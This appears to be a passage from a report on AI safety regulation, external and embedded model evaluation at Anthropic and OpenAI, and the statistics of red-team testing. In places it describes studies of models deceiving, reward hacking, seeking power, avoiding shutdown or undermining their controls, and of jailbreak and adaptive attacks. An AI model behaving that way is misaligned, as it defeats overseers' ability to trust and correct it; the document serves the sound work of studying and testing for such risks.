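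The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. These don't include medical errors such as a wrong dose of warfarin, so a signatory could follow the chapter closely without having a pharmacist review any of the model's answers.

### United States: publication first

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

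SB 53 does not require developers to run any particular test or hire an outside evaluator. A developer that used no outside evaluator can comply by disclosing that. But the law makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If its framework commits it to an outside test before release and it skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

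The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The warfarin answer would fall outside this definition too, even if it hurt 60 patients in 60 separate conversations.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments replaced this ban with duties similar to California's, so the act mainly requires developers to publish a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

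Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three major proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

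| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing before release | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, enforceable since August | Required | Optional |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary | Required of signatories | Required of signatories, with two exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | As the developer's own framework provides | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent |
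| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | As the developer's own framework provides | Optional |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Required for approval | By government |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluations | By government staff inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government evaluations, no binding standards | By government |

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to an October report from News From The States, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

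### China's numerical test

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 contains a pass mark, unlike any of the Western rules, and covers everyday harms that the EU and California leave out. Its full title is *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), and it was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded a technical document called TC260-003.

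The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but companies have little choice about following it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, explains that binding regulations from 2023 govern these services directly and that the requirements supply the practical detail. A compliance guide from Tech Jack Solutions describes the figures in the standard as the criteria a service must meet when it files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

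| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Programs scan training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model answers test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model gets requests it should refuse | 300 requests | 95% refused |
| The model gets requests it should answer | 300 requests | No more than 5% refused |

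The 96% mark and the last row come from TC260-003, the others from the guide to the new standard.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the English text of TC260-003, requires the test questions to cover 31 categories of risk. Eight concern breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern the rights of other people, including their health and privacy. The last two cover inaccurate and unreliable content in services with special safety needs, such as medical information. The pharmacist's objection to the warfarin answer would fall under these two if the regulator treated the chatbot as a medical service.

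TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each category in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The provider builds the bank and may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. People must judge a random sample of 1,000 answers. The provider then repeats the exercise with keyword matching and with a classifier, and the pass rate must reach 90% under each method. Human review is therefore more of a legal requirement in China than in California, although the reviewers may all work for the provider.

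### What a 90% pass mark means

To pass, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 900 of 1,000 questions drawn from its bank. These questions are about risky subjects and most people ask about other things, so failing a tenth of them doesn't mean that a tenth of answers to the public are unacceptable. Suppose that one real request in 1,000 resembles the questions in the bank, and that the model fails a tenth of those. A service that handles 50 million requests a day would then give 5,000 unacceptable answers a day. A different guess about the public's requests could make this figure ten times higher or lower, and the pass mark doesn't show which guess is right.

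The 90% is also an average over categories. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly, each category would have about 32, and a model could fail every question in three categories and still score about 90.3%. Small categories affect the score even less. If a bank of 2,000 had only the minimum 20 questions on unreliable medical content, a draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point.

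Each failure counts the same, whether the model insulted somebody's profession or gave instructions for violence. A regulator worried about severe harm would want a separate limit for the gravest categories, perhaps zero failures in a larger sample. (How much any sample can rule out is a question for statistics.)

The largest weakness is probably that the provider controls the question bank. Two providers can both report 92%, one on questions any chatbot would handle and the other on prompts written by experienced attackers. A provider can also train its model on its own questions. TC260-003 recommends updating the bank monthly, which helps a little, but the provider also writes the updates.

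The two refusal tests are a strength, since a model that refuses everything would pass the first and fail the second. The standard also sets a specific number that outsiders can dispute, whereas Anthropic's thresholds are described in words. CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and fast development in China's AI industry.

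### Government institutes and invited assessors

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the Commission, has had stronger legal powers than either since August 2026.

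In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of its reasoning model o3 as well as the final candidates for release. It named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as partners.

Companies also invite private assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three forms of this work. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team applies its own methods to a model. For GPT-5, such teams tested long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and some received versions of the model without safeguards.

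In a methodology review, outside evaluators check OpenAI's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI used this kind of review before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the big laboratories can run such an experiment. The reviewers examined the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. It also recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can judge some of the disagreement.

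The third form relies on specialists' judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a model trained to answer any request. They scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores are opinions about what a novice could do, since no novice took part.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It states that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The published contract excerpts define confidential information broadly, including an unreleased model's outputs, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An assessor who finds a serious fault in a model that OpenAI never releases may therefore be unable to publish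 anything about it. The accuracy review can also lead to disagreements about interpretation, and these contracts give OpenAI the final decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for this kind of access. Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months and giving it access to company code and computers. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and testers cannot examine these procedures by sending prompts to a model.

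Under Anthropic's arrangement, which came first, six METR employees work with company equipment and workspace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the arrangement, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. METR's earlier review was subject to such a veto. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants its evaluators to hold no equity in Anthropic.

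The first large result appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis.

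METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know which findings these are, but they can't check whether METR drew the right conclusions from what it saw. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

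The evaluators also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The disagreement was fairly mild, since nobody was asking Anthropic to withdraw a product, but under the old terms Anthropic could have stopped its publication.

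OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will look for models trying to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work resembles contract research more than an audit.

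Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms for an outside evaluation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders have no other way to examine. The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings.

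| | OpenAI's invited assessors, 2025 terms | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions; some without safeguards or with visible reasoning | Like an employee's | Selected models, tests and transcripts; not like an employee's |
| Payment | Offered; some decline | None, apart from free tokens | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
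| Redaction | OpenAI protects confidential information | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information |
| Publication | Needs OpenAI's approval | No veto; METR may disclose the effect of redactions | Editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models |

Interviews are another difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it also restricts what Apollo can publish from the people most likely to know about undocumented problems. Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-level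 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### The dispute over independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's authority whenever it wants, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard.

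METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, but the concern about revocable access remains. An evaluator that expects to need the company's permission again next year has a reason to be gentle, even if it takes no money and nobody mentions future access. METR lists five large companies that have given it access and tokens for its research, which would be hard to do without them.

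Other critics worry that a weak arrangement could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment could protect companies more than people. Apollo Research, which benefits from the new programmes, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely affect decisions.

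Developers reply that this work requires some secrecy. Anthropic argues that evaluators can see what the public cannot and then share their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI says that sensitive access requires strict security. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before findings are published.

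The case for restricting dangerous information is convincing, and evaluators largely accept it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security flaws such as universal jailbreaks, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that having evaluators work inside the company makes deep access easier to secure. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements.

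Claims of commercial secrecy are harder to judge, because a company has an incentive to call an embarrassing fact a secret. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but unfavourable findings will often depend on confidential evidence. The need for confidentiality is also not a reason to let the company choose or dismiss its evaluators, since bank supervisors keep secrets too and answer to the state.

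Researchers can test products already on the market without the company's permission. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that these researchers lack legal protection and have no proper channel for their findings, so many flaws go unreported. The paper proposes a standard flaw report, contract terms that protect good-faith research, and a centre to pass each report to every affected developer. These researchers would be free of the developer's control, but they would find the warfarin answer only after release, when the son could already have received it.

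## Statistics: what a finite test can rule out and how coverage is estimated

China's standard specifies 1,000 test questions, and Anthropic suggests at least 100 or 1,000 items, depending on the kind of test. A model that passes all of them may still fail in use, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare fault. But passing every item does put a likely upper limit on how common any fault is, and a larger sample makes that limit lower.

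### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share p of conversations, and testers draw n conversations at random. Each is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

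p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a model that failed at this limit would produce 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To lower the limit to 100 failures in 100 million, the testers would need three million clean conversations.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and drug regulators now require it when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In the fictional warfarin case, the model gave no dangerous answers in 100 attempts after the fix, so it might still give one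 to up to 3% of people who send that message. The rate was 12% before, so the fix almost certainly helped.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no failures, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to rule out a rate of 1% but not 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass it with no failures 59% of the time.

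Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, also argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts, meaning one with no failures, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a run with one failure would favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The number of prompts a regulator should demand also depends on how harmful the possible mistakes are. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than a needless delay, and the regulator starts out undecided between the two rates, it needs 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

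### Missed harms and related prompts

The derivation assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If they catch 80% of them, the test measures 0.8p instead of p, and the limit after 3,000 apparently clean conversations rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 125,000 failures in 100 million. (The 80% is an assumed figure; studies of judgement measure reviewers' real error rates.)

This correction is small, but it works only if the reviewers miss harms at random. The grader in the warfarin case passed every answer that combined an unsafe dose with advice to ring the doctor. Its sensitivity to that kind of harm was zero, even though its average sensitivity could still have been 80%, so a million clean grades would have put no upper limit on how often such answers occurred.

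The formula also treats each prompt as a separate draw, but testers often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. If a model handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so the variations add less information than their number suggests. The usual correction divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts are then worth about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%.

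In the model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is about 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the percentage of responses that are harmful, which cannot be calculated from the card.

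Finally, the test conversations have to resemble those the public will have. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the two sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they did the real queries. The attack prompts may still be close to what attackers send, since the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without some reason to think that the test resembles real use, a test that finds no failures puts an upper limit only on the failure rate for conversations like those tested.

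### The coverage table

An average can hide poor results in some conditions, as with China's pass mark, so testers can tabulate the conditions they care about and check how many conversations fall into each cell. For example, twelve kinds of harm, ten languages, three media (text, images and speech) and two conversation lengths make 12 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 720 cells. If testers spread 5,000 conversations evenly across these cells and find no failures, the upper limit they can put on the failure rate depends on how finely they divide the results.

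| Claim about | Clean conversations behind it | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| One harm | 417 | 0.7% |
| One harm in one language | 42 | 7% |
| One harm in one language and one medium | 14 | 19% |
| A single cell | 7 | 35% |

The first and last rows are compatible. If the model failed in 35% of long spoken conversations about self-harm in Hindi and never failed anywhere else, its average failure rate over the 720 cells would be about 0.05%, which is under the limit for the whole test. If every cell had a failure rate of 35%, about 35 of the 720 would show no failures in seven results by chance.

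Bringing the limit down to 1% in every cell would take 299 conversations per cell, or about 215,000 in total. At two minutes each, one person working full time would need about four years to read them. Testers therefore have to pool cells or leave some nearly empty. Pooling is reasonable if the conditions don't interact, for example if a model that refuses a request in written Hindi also refuses it in spoken Hindi. That assumption doesn't hold for a failure that needs three conditions at once, and people who write jailbreaks often combine conditions on purpose.

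The 720 cells also leave out the user's age, the system prompt and the tools the model can use. Adding just one condition with three values would cut the seven conversations per cell to two or three. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examines the model's own randomness, a condition that testers easily forget. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, one answer per prompt matched the majority verdict from 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. With three answers, agreement rose to 95%.

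Some cells matter much more than others, because more people use the model in that way or because a failure there would do more damage. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes measuring the share of real use that falls into conditions with fewer than some minimum number of test cases. By this measure, 60 nearly empty cells that together account for 0.1% of conversations are a small blind spot, while a single empty cell that accounts for 5% needs attention first. The measure accounts for usage but not severity, so testers would have to add a weight for severity themselves.

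### Kinds of failure that nobody has met yet

A coverage table contains only the conditions someone thought of. Statisticians estimate what it leaves out from the failures that testers have seen only once.

If reviewers sort 500 failure reports into kinds and 25 of the reports are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about 25 in 500, or 5%. This is because, if the reports arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, and the last one was new only if it was one of those 25. The probability that the next case belongs to a kind not seen so far is called the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published this way of estimating it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

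The 5% is a share of failures. If the 500 reports came from 50,000 conversations, about one conversation in 2,000 would contain an unseen kind of failure. The figure also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are, since either one fairly common kind or a thousand very rare ones could make up the 5%.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using this estimate, the share of reports seen once, to decide when to release software. They argue that a developer should care more about how many users will encounter a defect than about how many defects remain, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They also show that the estimate is, on average, slightly too high, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release.

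"On average" is an important qualification. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true missing mass 27.7%. But the estimate was at or above the truth in only 53% of the samples, so in nearly half of them a developer would have underestimated the risk. With 100 reports the figure was 89%. A formula by McAllester and Ortiz, quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives a margin of error that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds:

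1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

Here N is the number of reports and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 500 reports and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is 23 percentage points either way, so if the estimated missing mass is 5%, the formula guarantees only that the true value is between zero and 28%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take more than 250,000 reports. The formula covers the worst case, and the real error will usually be smaller, but an estimate of 5% from 500 reports is still rough.

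The reports also have to reflect how often users meet each defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a public bug list shows most defects once, however many people they affected, so nearly every defect looks rare. For this reason, they tested the method only on synthetic data. Their estimate ignores severity and applies to the software as it stood during the test. They state that defects hidden behind other defects are covered automatically, but that can't be true after a repair. Users who were stopped by the first defect can then meet the ones behind it, so the developer needs new reports.

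### Testing as the discovery of species

Biologists have the same problem when they survey insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds other software huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to crash it. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each path the tested software takes through its code corresponds to a species.

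In the main example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was below one in a million. Since an unseen crash would also be a new path, the estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input finds one.

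Böhme also estimated how many paths were missing, with a formula known as Chao1:

number of unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Applied to the 500 failure reports, with 25 kinds seen once and, say, ten seen twice, it gives 625/20, or about 31 unseen kinds that together account for 5% of failures.

Such an estimate can change substantially as testing continues. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, which the formula put at 77.6% of the total, implying nearly 6,400 paths. After a week the estimated total was only 5,408, so the fuzzer had probably found about 91% by the 12-hour mark. Forecasts of progress, by contrast, could be too low. Ten minutes into the run, Böhme's method predicted that the share of the library's code used in the test would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3% because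 the fuzzer, which adapts to what it finds, had reached a new part of the program.

Böhme makes clear that his estimates apply only to inputs that this particular fuzzer could produce. A human red team has the same limit, but nobody can list the prompts a group of people could have thought of.

### Two teams and their overlap

Another estimation method compares the findings of two teams. A 2015 column from USENIX, a computing association, recommends it for software security and uses the example of estimating how many frogs live in a pond. A researcher catches some frogs, marks them and releases them, then catches a second batch and counts how many are marked.

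Suppose team A finds 60 kinds of failure in a model, team B finds 50, and 30 kinds are on both lists. Team B found 30 of team A's 60, or half. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, its 50 kinds imply a total of 100:

N ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 kinds, so about 20 remain unfound. Statisticians prefer a version of the estimate that corrects for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 99 here. The usual 95% interval runs from about 84 to 115, so between about 4 and 35 kinds could remain unfound.

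The estimate assumes that both teams test the same unchanged model, that one team finding a fault doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, and that every fault is about equally easy to find. Red teams rarely meet the last two conditions. If both teams have read the same papers and tried the same jailbreaks, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance. With 45 kinds in common instead of 30, the estimate drops to 67 in all. The teams have already found 65, so they would report that they had found nearly everything, even though they share a blind spot.

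Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team concentrates on chemistry and the other on fraud, and they share only ten findings, the estimate is 300. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this error in a study that counted citations once by label and once by name. An author needs to use only one of the two, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too high. The paper traces the method's use on software defects to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list as one catch.

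Someone also has to decide which findings count as the same kind of failure. A reviewer who treats a double dose of warfarin and a double dose of insulin as the same kind will find more overlap, and estimate fewer missing kinds, than one who separates them. The Good-Turing estimate also depends on this choice, because with narrow enough definitions every report is the only one of its kind.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method by estimating how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its logs when the true number was known. In his main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). He excluded another 23 runs because of problems with the data. If these count as failures, the share drops to 90%.

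In separate simulations, he broke the assumptions one at a time. When the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the third record also could not capture, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. These intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have noticed the problem from the output. When he matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true number only 40% of the time in one of two environments. In red teaming, the equivalent of the first case would be a harm that both teams tend to miss for the same reason, and the only protection is to know how the teams worked.

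### What red teamers do to the estimates

Good red teamers look for weak points and follow up what they find instead of sampling at random. This helps them find more faults but makes coverage estimates less reliable. A bounty programme that pays only for new discoveries might collect 500 reports of 500 different kinds, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 100%. A team that finds one jailbreak and files 200 variations of it would lower the estimate from 25 in 500 to 25 in 700 without learning anything about unseen kinds.

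*CART* (2026) describes an automated attacker that uses each result to choose its next test. The attacker found more failures than a fixed list of prompts on every model for which the researchers had a comparison, but they warn that the results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

The rule of three has the same problem when a test finds no failures. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A single trial can still be informative if testers know how often such a campaign succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones (hypothetical figures). A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure multiplies those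 odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, developers need a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that they almost never publish the result of such a check. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure.

A developer who wants both a list of faults and a failure rate needs two tests, one in which red teamers search freely and one that uses a random sample of realistic conversations. The random sample will contain few or no severe failures.

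### Forecasting from near misses

The methods so far treat an answer as either a pass or a failure. But a model that refuses a request once may grant it on the five-hundredth attempt, and some requests come much closer to being granted than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to predict failures that have not yet happened.

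They start by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will show the harmful behaviour. They are mainly interested in the highest of these probabilities, because a few dangerous queries often carry most of the risk. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Then they fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

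log(1/n) = a × score + b

Extending the line to larger n gives the expected score of the worst of n queries, and the formula for the score converts this back into a probability. The line is straight if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample tends towards under fairly general conditions. The paper gives reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution but doesn't prove that it applies.

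Suppose, for example, that the elicitation probability p is 0.1% for the worst of 100 queries and 1% for the worst of 1,000. A tester who took one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failure. Yet the tenfold increase in queries has reduced −log p by a third. If each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce a failure 4.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

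The same line also yields forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold and of the chance of at least one harmful output when each of n queries gets one answer. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one.

The main test used 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological subjects, all written by a Claude model without safeguards. The researchers made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with the results from up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 simulated ones for the chance of at least one harmful output. Another test used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. The baseline forecasting method assumed that all the scores, not just the highest, follow a normal distribution.

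| Forecast | Average error, Jones and colleagues | Average error, comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries over a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Some very bad misses raise that average, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative. A developer relying on it would therefore get false reassurance about a third of the time.

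Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because this can be calculated without generating any answers. But a model can give the same information in many other ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore sampled 100 or 500 full answers per query and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecast for the worst query had an average error of 0.17 on a log10 scale, or a factor of about 1.5. When some query in the larger set succeeded more than half the time but none in the small set had, the forecast had predicted this in 75% of cases. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but it covers only 10,000 queries per substance and prompt style, at most 100 times the number used for the forecast.

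The forecasts also helped in choosing between a cheap automated attacker and an expensive one. Using them led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that was more often better. When the two differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Except in simulation, the forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean a factor of a million. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same source. Attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, so a line fitted to old attacks may predict new ones poorly.

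### Work since Jones

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the fixed sentence with a judge that reads complete answers. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they asked once and took the most likely wording, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

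Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting its internal calculations, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would by repeatedly sampling the original model.

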